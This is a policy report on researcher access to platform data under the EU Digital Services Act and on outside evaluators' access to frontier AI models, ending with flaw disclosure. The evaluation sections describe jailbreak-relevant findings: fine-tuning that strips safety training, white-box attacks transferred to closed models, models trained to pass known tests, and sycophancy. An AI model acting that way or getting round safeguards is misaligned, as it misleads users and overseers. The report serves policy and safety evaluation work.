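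Researchers can use Article 40 only to study "systemic risks" in the EU or companies' efforts to reduce them. The DSA's broad list of these risks includes the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. A chatbot that told tuberculosis patients in the EU to stop their treatment early could therefore qualify as a risk to public health.

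### Public and internal data

Article 40(12) covers data that is publicly accessible on a service, such as public posts, and has applied since 2023. Researchers, including those at nonprofits, apply directly to the company. The company must provide the data "without undue delay", and in real time if that is technically possible. This lets researchers collect in bulk the public posts that anyone can already read one at a time.

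Article 40(4) covers internal data. A national regulator decides who may request it and gives successful applicants the status of "vetted researcher". This route depended on a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that took effect on October 29, 2025, about 20 months later than planned.

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list the conditions for access. Under both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only what their study needs. Under Article 40(4), they must also belong to a research organization and promise to publish their results free of charge. EU law defines a research organization as a university or other body that works on a nonprofit or public-interest basis and whose primary goal is research or teaching that involves research. Researchers don't have to be based in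 the EU, but an artist or freelance journalist who doesn't belong to such an organization can use only the route for public data.

### A request for TikTok data

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes in detail one of the first applications for internal data. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which hidden influencer marketing and paid live streams on TikTok seemed to have given some candidates an unfair advantage. They requested public posts that TikTok's research tool had failed to deliver and three kinds of internal data: how often users shared videos outside TikTok, which content they had reported, and the company's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

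The team applied on October 28, 2025, the day the Commission opened its online portal for requests. Each EU country has a DSA regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers may apply to the regulator in their own country or the one in the country where the company has its EU base, but the regulator in the company's country always makes the decision. TikTok's EU base is in Ireland, so the Dutch regulator gave only a non-binding opinion, and the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decided the case under Irish law.

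The regulator has 80 working days, about 16 weeks, to approve or refuse an application, though it may extend the deadline if it gives reasons. Coimisiún na Meán refused this one on February 19, 2026. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions that applicants must meet, and the team failed five of them:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organization | Not proved |
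| Independence from commercial interests | Not explained fully enough |
| Disclosure of funding | No objection reported |
| Data security and confidentiality | Not proved |
| Need for the data and time frames requested | Not justified |
| Contribution to understanding systemic risks in the EU | No objection reported |
| Free publication of results | Not clear what the team would publish, given data protection concerns |

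Some of these failures were easy to avoid. All three researchers worked full time at universities, but they sent proof of this in a language other than English or Irish, the only two the Irish regulator accepts. Other failures came from treating the application like a request for a research grant. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise applicants to treat it as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. When several universities take part, they may also need a contract that says who is liable if data leaks.

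Goanta and Iamnitchi don't blame the regulator. They applied before it published its guidance, partly to test the process, and they think strict safeguards are appropriate for such sensitive data. But the work they recommend is much easier for a large university than for a small research group, and most researchers have no regular contact with the specialists this work requires.

### From approval to publication

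If Coimisiún na Meán had approved the application, it would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request", a legal demand that specifies the data and how the researchers will use it. Under Article 40, the company then has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that providing access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The company must propose an alternative, such as different data that would still answer the research question, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide.

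A company that disagrees can go to court or ask for mediation, but the regulator doesn't have to take part in mediation and can end it if it takes too long. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide to the Irish procedure, advises that companies that think a researcher isn't entitled to any data may need to appeal as soon as the reasoned request arrives. Even without an extension, mediation or a court case, a researcher could wait nearly five months from application to a final demand for data.

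The regulator chooses a method of access that suits the data. A company might send less sensitive records directly to the researchers. For more sensitive records, researchers may have to work in a secure processing environment, a computer system where they can analyze the data without receiving a copy. The company must explain what the data means, for example by supplying codebooks and records of changes. It can't restrict which analysis software researchers use unless the regulator's terms allow it. The regulator can also end access if the researchers stop meeting the conditions.

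Researchers must publish their results within a reasonable time, but they usually can't publish the data. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that this makes peer review difficult, because reviewers can't check the analysis without seeing the records. The regulator could address this by letting a second team repeat the work in the same secure environment, although that team would presumably have to apply separately.

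### How many researchers have received internal data

National regulators had received 49 applications for internal data by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for social media data, and their topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features. The Commission said regulators were assessing these applications, although Ireland had already refused the TikTok request in February.

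In a conference talk on September 16, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, reported that regulators had not yet approved any applications, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). If her information was complete, nobody had obtained internal data through Article 40(4) almost eleven months after the route opened. Weller described several rounds of questions before a regulator even considers approval, so many applications were probably still in progress rather than rejected.

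Several researchers predicted these delays after an 18-month pilot with the Commission and national regulators. Their paper, *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), describes misaligned incentives, a large imbalance between platforms and universities, and procedural bottlenecks. It recommends simpler procedures and funding for independent research infrastructure.

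Ireland is the most obvious bottleneck, because most of the designated companies have their EU base there. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, encourages researchers in other EU countries to apply through their own regulators first, but it still has to make a full assessment. A study that compares several platforms needs a separate application for each one. The Mediterranean media observatory MedDMO surveyed 14 national regulators in June and July 2026. Its report, *DSA implementation in practice* (2026), emphasizes that the law's daily operation depends on national institutions, their resources and how well they coordinate.

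Access to public data has a longer but uneven record. Bruns reports on his blog, snurb.info, that X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. In June 2025 the Commission legally bound the shopping site AliExpress to its promises to improve researchers' access, and that October it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were not giving researchers adequate access.

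### The fine against X

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. According to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, the Commission found that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users, that its advertisement database was unreliable and lacked important information, and that its terms and procedures obstructed research. Of the total fine, €40 million was for obstructing research.

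The decision became public in January 2026, when the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee in the US released a partly redacted copy. Marsh and Seiling (2026) describe its contents in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Both work for organizations that campaign for or monitor data access, but their account draws on the decision's evidence, which includes X's internal documents. For five months after Article 40(12) took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved nobody. In May 2024 it approved 4.7% of applications. X told the Commission that three employees, all part-time, worked on these requests. It sometimes took over a month to reply to applicants but demanded that they answer its questions within two weeks.

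The Commission also found that X had unlawfully rejected researchers based outside the EU and required proof that a study was "directly and exclusively" about risks in the EU. It held that the research has to concern those risks, but researchers don't have to be based in the EU. Someone in the United States may study election interference around the world if the comparison helps explain what could happen in European elections. Researchers who want public data also don't need to belong to an institution, and X can't charge them for it.

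The ruling on scraping matters most to people who test AI systems. Scraping means using software to collect data from a website automatically, which X's terms prohibited. The Commission ruled that contract terms that stop eligible researchers from independently collecting public data are "in direct contradiction with Art. 40.12". In its view, researchers don't need to ask permission first, because waiting for an answer could cause an undue delay. X may still detect and block their software, and they would then have to prove their eligibility before continuing.

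This right works like a small legal safe harbor, except that the company can't withdraw it. It protects less research than the voluntary promises that Longpre and colleagues proposed, since it covers only studies of systemic risks in the EU that use public data. Researchers must also be able to protect any personal data they collect. However, they don't need X's consent or a promise from X to treat them as acting in good faith.

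X agreed to give eligible researchers free access, process applications faster and stop prohibiting them from scraping public data, the European Commission reported on July 16 in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to make these changes, after which an independent auditor will check them. The board of national regulators had advised in June that the plan was insufficient, largely because of weaknesses in the audit. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must follow.

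X and its owner, Elon Musk, are also trying to overturn the fine at the EU's General Court. A related company, X.AI Holdings, filed its own case in February 2026. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) lists the company's eight arguments, most of which concern its liability, the fairness of the procedure or the other violations. The seventh is that the Commission read Article 40(12) too broadly and imposed duties that the text doesn't contain. If the court accepts that argument, researchers could lose the ruling on scraping even if the rest of the fine survives.

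The US Justice Department applied in September to support X, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026). The Commission responded that it had a "very solid case" and plenty of evidence. The court had not yet ruled.

### What counts as data

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", and companies have used the gap to argue for narrow definitions. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, examined ten responses to the Commission's consultation on the draft rules. The responses covered 15 of the 25 services then designated. Amazon and Booking.com wanted the word to mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta argued that companies should not have to create data that they don't already collect, for example by building new software to record it.

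The delegated act supports a broader reading. Its introduction gives examples of what researchers might request, such as users' profile data, their histories of engagement with content, records of changes to moderation, and internal documents. It also mentions the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a feature to different users and compares what they do. Under Amazon's definition, the TikTok researchers could not have asked for TikTok's enforcement guidelines, which might explain why the company left some political videos online.

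Meta's point is harder to dismiss, because a company can ask for changes to a request by saying it doesn't have the data. The regulator can check that claim. But if a company has never recorded the language of its users' health questions, a researcher who wants totals by language may get only the conversations themselves and have to classify them. That raises more serious privacy problems than a table of totals would.

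Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold to help researchers decide what to ask for. Annabell found that Meta and Google mostly linked to existing datasets and tools, while Zalando, an online fashion retailer, listed a much wider range, including A/B tests and moderation documents. Weller called the catalogues underdeveloped and superficial. Researchers may request data that isn't in the catalogues, but they have to justify every item, which is harder when the company doesn't say what exists.

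### Privacy, trade secrets and censorship

Platforms objected to the rules on privacy grounds, arguing that researchers might handle sensitive data carelessly. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell data. This is inconsistent, but the risk remains, because some of the internal data that researchers want, such as private messages or chatbot conversations, is more sensitive than the public posts that X sells. Someone who asks ChatGPT about an illness may reveal their name, workplace and family circumstances in the same conversation, and removing every identifying detail from free text is difficult.

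The DSA addresses this mainly through the conditions it places on access. Researchers must comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and studies likely to pose a high risk to people's rights require a formal risk assessment. A secure environment prevents researchers from taking a copy of the data. These safeguards make access slower, as the TikTok application shows, but they allow studies that would be unacceptable if researchers could download the records.

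Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse access. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency says that commercial considerations shouldn't lead to automatic refusal, and that the regulator should instead change how researchers use the data, for example by requiring confidentiality.

American opponents of the DSA call it a censorship law. The House Judiciary Committee's Republicans presented the X decision as "the EU's full secret censorship decision", and the Christian legal group ADF International used similar language in *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026). A Commission spokesperson responded that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

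The charge of censorship fits Article 40 poorly. Marsh and Seiling note that the data at issue in the X case was already available to anyone who paid at least $5,000 a month, and the article gives neither researchers nor regulators a power to remove posts. The concern applies more to the parts of the DSA that require companies to reduce risks such as "negative effects on civic discourse", since a cautious company could do so by suppressing lawful opinions. Research could add to that pressure by showing where a platform is failing to reduce these risks. But the DSA also lists freedom of expression among the rights it covers, so research could also show that a platform was removing too much.

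The United States has no equivalent of Article 40. Senators from both parties introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and again in 2023, but it has stalled in Congress. Under the bill, the National Science Foundation would review research proposals, and social media companies would have to supply data for those it approved.

### The request for data on Google's AI Overviews

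One early application for internal data concerned Google's AI Overviews, the widely used AI summaries that appear above the links in its search results. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that studies automated systems, feared that people would read the summaries instead of visiting news sites, depriving those sites of the traffic that pays for their reporting. The summaries could also be wrong. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch received several that still named Olaf Scholz as chancellor of Germany, months after he had left office.

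In the last week of October 2025, AlgorithmWatch requested data on how many people still visited websites after a search and how many stayed on Google to read the AI overview. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group sent the request to the German regulator for an initial assessment. The final decision belonged to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because Google's EU base is in Ireland.

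Only Google knows what its users do after a search. Outside tests also can't show why Google's AI Overviews change. After AlgorithmWatch joined a complaint about the feature, overviews seemed to appear less often for political searches, but the group could not tell whether Google had changed something in response.

Published accounts of the request conflict. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote on September 4 that AlgorithmWatch was "already using" its access as a vetted researcher. But in the press release they link to, which announced the investigation, AlgorithmWatch said only that it was requesting data. On September 16, Weller said that regulators had not yet approved any application. AlgorithmWatch therefore had probably not received Google's data by mid-September 2026, although the normal deadline for a decision had passed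 in February. It is not publicly clear whether AlgorithmWatch was still waiting or had been refused.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. The DSA has no category for AI chatbots, but it defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT can now do this. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of its search function in the EU, over three times the threshold. OpenAI has four months from notification, until January 2027, to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

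OpenAI's European company is in Ireland, so applications for its internal data will go to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. If a researcher applied at the start of January and the regulator took its full 80 working days, a decision would come around the end of April. By then OpenAI might have replaced the model the researcher wanted to study, so it is important to request records of past versions as well as current ones.

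OpenAI could challenge the designation in court. Zalando and Amazon lost their challenges at the General Court and have appealed, and the court rejected a case by the porn site Stripchat in October 2026. These rulings suggest that OpenAI would find it difficult to escape the designation entirely, but they didn't settle how the law applies to a service that only sometimes acts as a search engine.

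Suppose two people in Dublin ask ChatGPT in Polish whether they can stop taking tuberculosis medicine after two months. ChatGPT searches the web and cites a medical site for the first person, but answers the second from what the model learned in training. The DSA clearly covers the first answer. Article 34 requires companies to assess risks from their service and its "related systems", and whether the DSA covers the second answer depends on what that phrase means.

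Vermeulen and Lemoine, who argued in 2023 for treating ChatGPT as a search engine, think there is a case for calling its ordinary chat function a related system. People type search queries and other questions into the same box, and may not notice whether ChatGPT has searched the web before it replies. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision doesn't appear to separate the functions.

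The argument against extending the designation to ChatGPT's other functions is that someone who asks it to rewrite a letter isn't searching, and the designation rests on the number of people who use search. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging service, which suggests that one app can contain both covered and uncovered functions. That distinction would have little meaning if the Commission treated everything connected to a search engine as a related system.

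Even the narrower reading would cover part of the underlying model. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that a model's design and training affect which sources ChatGPT selects and how it presents them. A researcher could therefore ask why ChatGPT recommends one medical site over another, even if the regulator refused to provide data on conversations that involved no search. The Commission will probably have to decide where the boundary lies when it reviews OpenAI's first risk assessment or receives the first disputed request.

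### What researchers could request from OpenAI

The delegated act's examples suggest several kinds of data that a vetted researcher could plausibly request, although no regulator has yet ruled on any of them:

- **Totals.** The number of health questions that people in the EU ask in each language, and how often ChatGPT searches the web before it answers.
- **Sources.** The websites that ChatGPT cites, and how many users click through to them. This would be close to what AlgorithmWatch requested from Google.
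- **Experiments.** The results of A/B tests in which OpenAI compared two versions of its search function.
- **Change records.** The dates on which OpenAI changed a model or filter, which would help outside testers explain why their results differ from one month to the next.
- **Internal documents.** The evidence behind OpenAI's risk assessments. This might include its data protection assessments, which are likely to be mandatory where a company identifies systemic risks, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the board of European data protection authorities.
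- **Conversations.** A sample of real questions and answers, with names removed, in a secure environment. This would be the most useful data for finding dangerous advice and the hardest to obtain, because of its privacy risks.

Article 40 very probably doesn't cover model weights, because they don't record what happened on the service and don't resemble any of the delegated act's examples. OpenAI could also argue that access to them would endanger its security and trade secrets. A separate EU law, the AI Act, deals with evaluation of the model itself. Article 40 also doesn't apply to chatbots the Commission has not designated, such as Claude, and the designation of ChatGPT probably doesn't extend to products other companies build with OpenAI's models.

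The requirement to study risks in the EU would limit the Hausa study described at the start of this report. A researcher could not use Article 40 only to count dangerous answers given to patients in Nigeria. A study of Maltese, Irish or another language with little training data would fit better, and it might include Hausa as a comparison if that helped explain the risk in the EU. The Commission accepted similar reasoning about public data in the X case, but regulators have not said whether they will accept it for internal data.

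ChatGPT has no public feed for researchers to copy, but anyone can get an answer from it by asking. Whether that makes its answers publicly accessible data is unsettled. If it does, the Commission's reasoning in the X case would stop OpenAI from using its terms to prohibit eligible researchers from collecting answers automatically. OpenAI will also have to publish a database of the advertisements it shows, but that reveals little about ChatGPT's answers.

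Such a ruling would protect someone who used a script to ask ordinary health questions in 20 languages. It would be less likely to protect someone who asked for poison recipes, because OpenAI could argue that text its safeguards are meant to block isn't publicly accessible.

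## Duties to open the AI model itself to outside evaluators

A researcher with OpenAI's conversation records could count the dangerous answers ChatGPT has already given, but wouldn't learn what the underlying model could do for someone who got past its filters. To find that out, a researcher has to test the model itself, often in ways the public product doesn't allow. An external evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that gets access to test a model, by agreement or under a rule.

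*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) framed the debate over how much access external evaluators need. With black-box access, an evaluator can only enter text and read the reply. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine and alter everything inside the model. Grey-box access is anything in between.

### What each level of access reveals

The table divides access into seven levels. Each can answer a question that the one before it can't.

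| Access | What the evaluator can do | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Type questions into the public product | Does it ever give dangerous advice? |
| API | Send thousands of requests by script | How often does it give that advice? |
| Output probabilities | See how likely the model was to produce each word | How likely is a dangerous answer that never appeared in the test? |
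| Written reasoning | Read what the model writes before it answers | Does a low score reflect inability or a refusal to try? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on new examples | How easily could someone undo its safety training? |
| Version with fewer safeguards | Test the model without its refusal training or filters | How much could it help an attacker if its safeguards failed? |
| Weights | Examine and change the model's internal calculations | Does it have a hidden flaw that no prompt has triggered? |

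Output probabilities are most useful for measuring rare failures. Suppose a patient asks a model about their tuberculosis treatment, and the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of telling them to stop early. An evaluator who asked the same question 1,000 times would have about a 1% chance of seeing that answer. With the output probabilities, the evaluator could calculate the probability of the answer directly, although only for one wording at a time.

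Fine-tuning can reveal knowledge that a model's safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid that training. But if a fine-tuned model still gives poor answers about poisons, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the examples were badly chosen. Testing a "helpful-only" version, which the company never trained to refuse harmful requests, gives clearer evidence of what the model knows.

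Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views, to show what access to a model's internals adds. A black-box evaluator can only compare the model's answers to people who call themselves liberal or conservative. An evaluator with white-box access can also check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two groups. If a classifier can't tell the groups apart from that activity, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to a user's politics.

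The access levels don't strictly track the risk of misuse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies a helpful-only version of a model as black-box access because a company can offer it through an ordinary API, even though it could be very useful to a criminal. Evaluators also need information about how the company trained and tested the model. OpenAI once confirmed to METR that its internal results didn't contradict METR's findings, but METR learned much less from this than it would have from the results themselves.

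### Whether deeper access finds more flaws

Casper and colleagues list 15 evaluation techniques, only four of which are possible with black-box access. They mainly argue that black-box tests can find flaws but can't rule out others, because nobody can try every possible input. A developer that knows the test questions can also train a model to pass without fixing the underlying flaw.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Evaluators can easily query an AI system many times, the results reflect how it behaves in practice, and the company takes less risk than it would by opening the model. The paper does not settle when an audit needs more access. Black-box access would probably be enough to measure the quality of health advice in Hausa, since patients see only the answers. It is less adequate for finding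 rare failures or abilities that safeguards conceal.

In 2024 the case for white-box attacks was strongest for image-recognition models, because an attacker can adjust pixels by tiny amounts but can't do the same with words. Even so, researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as white-box attacks on downloadable models, then tried them on the closed ones. This supports the argument for deeper access, but also means outsiders can get some of the benefit without a company's help.

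Later experiments support the same conclusion. Charnock and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, one led by Che and the other by Hofstätter, as evidence that working on a model's internals can uncover dangerous abilities that tests of its replies miss. Che's team studied models with downloadable weights, so the benefit may differ for a closed model behind several filters. The 2026 study of refusals in neglected languages also required access to weights to show that models had detected harmful requests too weakly to refuse them. Charnock and colleagues ran no experiments and don't estimate how many more flaws deeper access would reveal.

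Evaluators also need time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had a week at most to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

### What the EU code promises evaluators

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The term is narrower than in the DSA, because the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. Companies can show they meet these duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety and security chapter.

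The chapter requires companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to public health. A model's wrong answers to malaria questions in Hausa would probably not count as such a risk, because small models make the same mistakes and most of the patients live outside the EU.

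Companies that sign the chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test a model before release. These evaluators receive, "as appropriate", the model's internal activity, raw outputs, written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get enough computing power, staff support and time. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. A company can skip external evaluation if the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

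After release, companies promise an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question
- that version's written reasoning, if available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, along with its written reasoning where available

The exemption for similar or safer models applies here too. Companies must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators, and these criteria can be stricter for the less-guarded version. Companies may use the results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train models on the tests without the evaluators' permission.

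Companies also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. The promise therefore covers closed accounts as well as lawsuits. It has five conditions:

- Evaluators don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the company expressly allows it.
- They don't intentionally access, change or use confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they do access such data, they collect only what is necessary, don't spread it, and delete it as soon as legally possible.
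- They don't deliberately use the access to do anything that could seriously endanger public safety or security.
- They don't use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others. Disclosure under an agreed policy and timetable doesn't count as a threat.
- They follow the company's published disclosure procedure. It can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

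These terms are better for evaluators than most voluntary company promises, and 30 business days is about half the 90-day wait in the 2024 safe harbor draft. But the promise appears to cover only evaluators the company has accepted, so it wouldn't protect someone who opened an ordinary account and started testing. The company also decides what number is "adequate". An individual can qualify, but only if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, according to the glossary reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025).

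The code also doesn't specifically guarantee these evaluators access to output probabilities, fine-tuning or the model's internal activity after release. Before release, the level of access depends largely on what "appropriate" means. Charnock and colleagues think it could mean anything from black-box access for a minor update to white-box access for a major advance in capabilities.

### Who signed and what the AI Office can enforce

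The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the promises to evaluators. Meta had not signed by late July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). DeepSeek isn't on the list either. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but can choose another way to show that they do.

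Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order a company to reduce risks. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

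The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. The AI Office has limited staff for this work. A Commission official told Soares in July that 34 people worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

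These powers give access to the regulator, not to researchers. Outside experts can advise the regulator, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints about AI systems, for whistleblowers, and for businesses that build on other companies' models. None of these channels is clearly meant for a researcher whose application to test a model has failed.

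It is unclear whether any outside researcher has used the code's terms to get access after a model's release. The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 don't settle the question, because they took place before release and involved established testing organizations.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose information about their most advanced models, but neither gives outsiders a right to test them. Both laws require a report when a company releases a new model. In it, large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A developer that invited no evaluators could apparently comply by reporting that none took part.

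New York's original act required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the final version dropped this requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that California's final law doesn't require third-party audits either, although the state's expert working group had recommended them.

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's Department of Financial Services will enforce it and has broad authority to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers can remove details from their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must justify the removals and keep records (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Disclosure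 may still pressure companies, because customers and journalists can see which ones let outsiders test their models.

### Arguments for and against a legal duty

The main argument for requiring access is that a company can withdraw voluntary access from evaluators who criticize it. Even if it never does, evaluators who depend on its goodwill have a reason to soften their findings. Casper and colleagues argue that without legal requirements, developers have strong incentives to limit what auditors can see. They note that Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. A duty on every major developer would also keep a company that allowed four weeks of testing from losing time to a rival that allowed only one week.

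Opponents can point to real security risks. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. That is a reasonable answer on trade secrets, but it doesn't address the risk of outsiders misusing the model itself.

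The less-guarded version is the most dangerous to share because a malicious evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack, so a legal duty to provide it to anyone who asked would be hard to defend. The EU code avoids this problem by letting companies set stricter selection criteria and security measures for that version, though a company could also use those criteria to exclude its critics.

External evaluation also takes up a company's staff time and can delay a release. If developers keep changing a model during the 20 business days before release, evaluators may test a version that differs from the final one. A legal duty wouldn't solve that problem unless it also required companies to let evaluators retest the final version or to report what had changed.

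### Testing on company premises or through a neutral host

Evaluators rarely need their own copy of a model. They could use 10 of the 15 techniques that Casper and colleagues list if they could run any analysis on the company's servers without copying the weights. Full white-box access would add only one more, copying the weights. The other four require documents, data or code.

For example, an evaluator might want to know whether Claude's internal activity distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones as clearly in Hausa as in English. The evaluator could submit 200 requests of each kind in both languages and receive only a score for how well the activity separated them, so Anthropic would reveal very little about how it built the model.

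Remote access is harder to secure when evaluators design their own analyses, because some combinations of internal measurements could let them reconstruct the model's weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting companies object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate the dispute. They also describe a system in which evaluators develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one.

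Evaluators could instead work in a secure room at the company, which would give them more freedom with less risk of a leak. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. But without a legal right of entry, AI evaluators would still need the company's invitation, and few independent researchers could afford weeks of travel.

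Both arrangements could let the company watch the tests and learn which weaknesses a critic was looking for. For external evaluations before release, the EU code forbids companies from storing or analyzing the inputs and outputs without permission. However, a company that keeps no records would struggle to notice an evaluator misusing the less-guarded version. A neutral host, such as a university or government institute, could keep the records and release them only if there was evidence of misuse. It could also select the evaluators so the company couldn't turn away its critics.

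A host that ran the model itself would need a copy of the weights, which would give thieves another place to steal them from. If the host only passed requests to the company's servers, the weights would stay with the company, but evaluators would have to trust that the company was running the right model. Cryptographic proofs might eventually let evaluators verify this, but Charnock and colleagues say such tools must become more efficient before companies can use them reliably at scale.

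For most tests, the best compromise seems to be a host that passes researchers' requests to the company's servers. Researchers would visit the company only for work that remote access can't support safely. The host would still need a legal right to connect, because otherwise the company could cut it off as easily as it can close a researcher's account.

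## Flaw reports and bug bounties

Only the company that runs a closed model can fix its flaws, so an outside researcher who finds one has to report it to someone who can act on it.

Software security researchers report flaws through a routine called coordinated disclosure. For example, a researcher might notice that a hospital's booking website shows one patient's records to another. The researcher privately tells the company that makes the software and lists the steps that expose the records. The company repeats those steps to confirm the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a patch. The researcher stays silent for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Once customers can install the patch, both sides publish details of the flaw. The flaw then gets an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so that other hospitals can check whether they run the faulty version. If several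 companies use the same code, a coordinator such as CERT at Carnegie Mellon University can warn them all and arrange a common publication date.

Keeping the flaw secret protects patients until the patch is ready, and the deadline stops the company from ignoring the report. Both depend on the flaw being a specific mistake, one that shows the wrong records every time someone follows the reported steps, until the patch fixes it.

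### Why AI flaws don't fit the routine

Many AI flaws appear in only some of a system's answers. Suppose a chatbot tells tuberculosis patients to stop treatment early in 2% of its answers to a question in Hausa. An employee who checks a report of this flaw by asking the question ten times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once. A useful report therefore has to give a failure rate and the number of attempts, since a screenshot of one bad answer proves little. Five of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding some AI flaws from their programs.

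Repairs are also less certain than correcting a faulty line of code. The company can add a filter, change the model's standing instructions or train the model further. But a filter that catches the question in English may miss it in Hausa, and training that makes the model more cautious may also make it refuse harmless questions. Improvement is also difficult to measure. If 20 of 1,000 answers were dangerous before the repair and 12 of 1,000 afterward, chance alone could explain the difference. The flaw may also return in the next version of the model. The developer of a downloadable model can release a corrected version but can't change the copies people already have.

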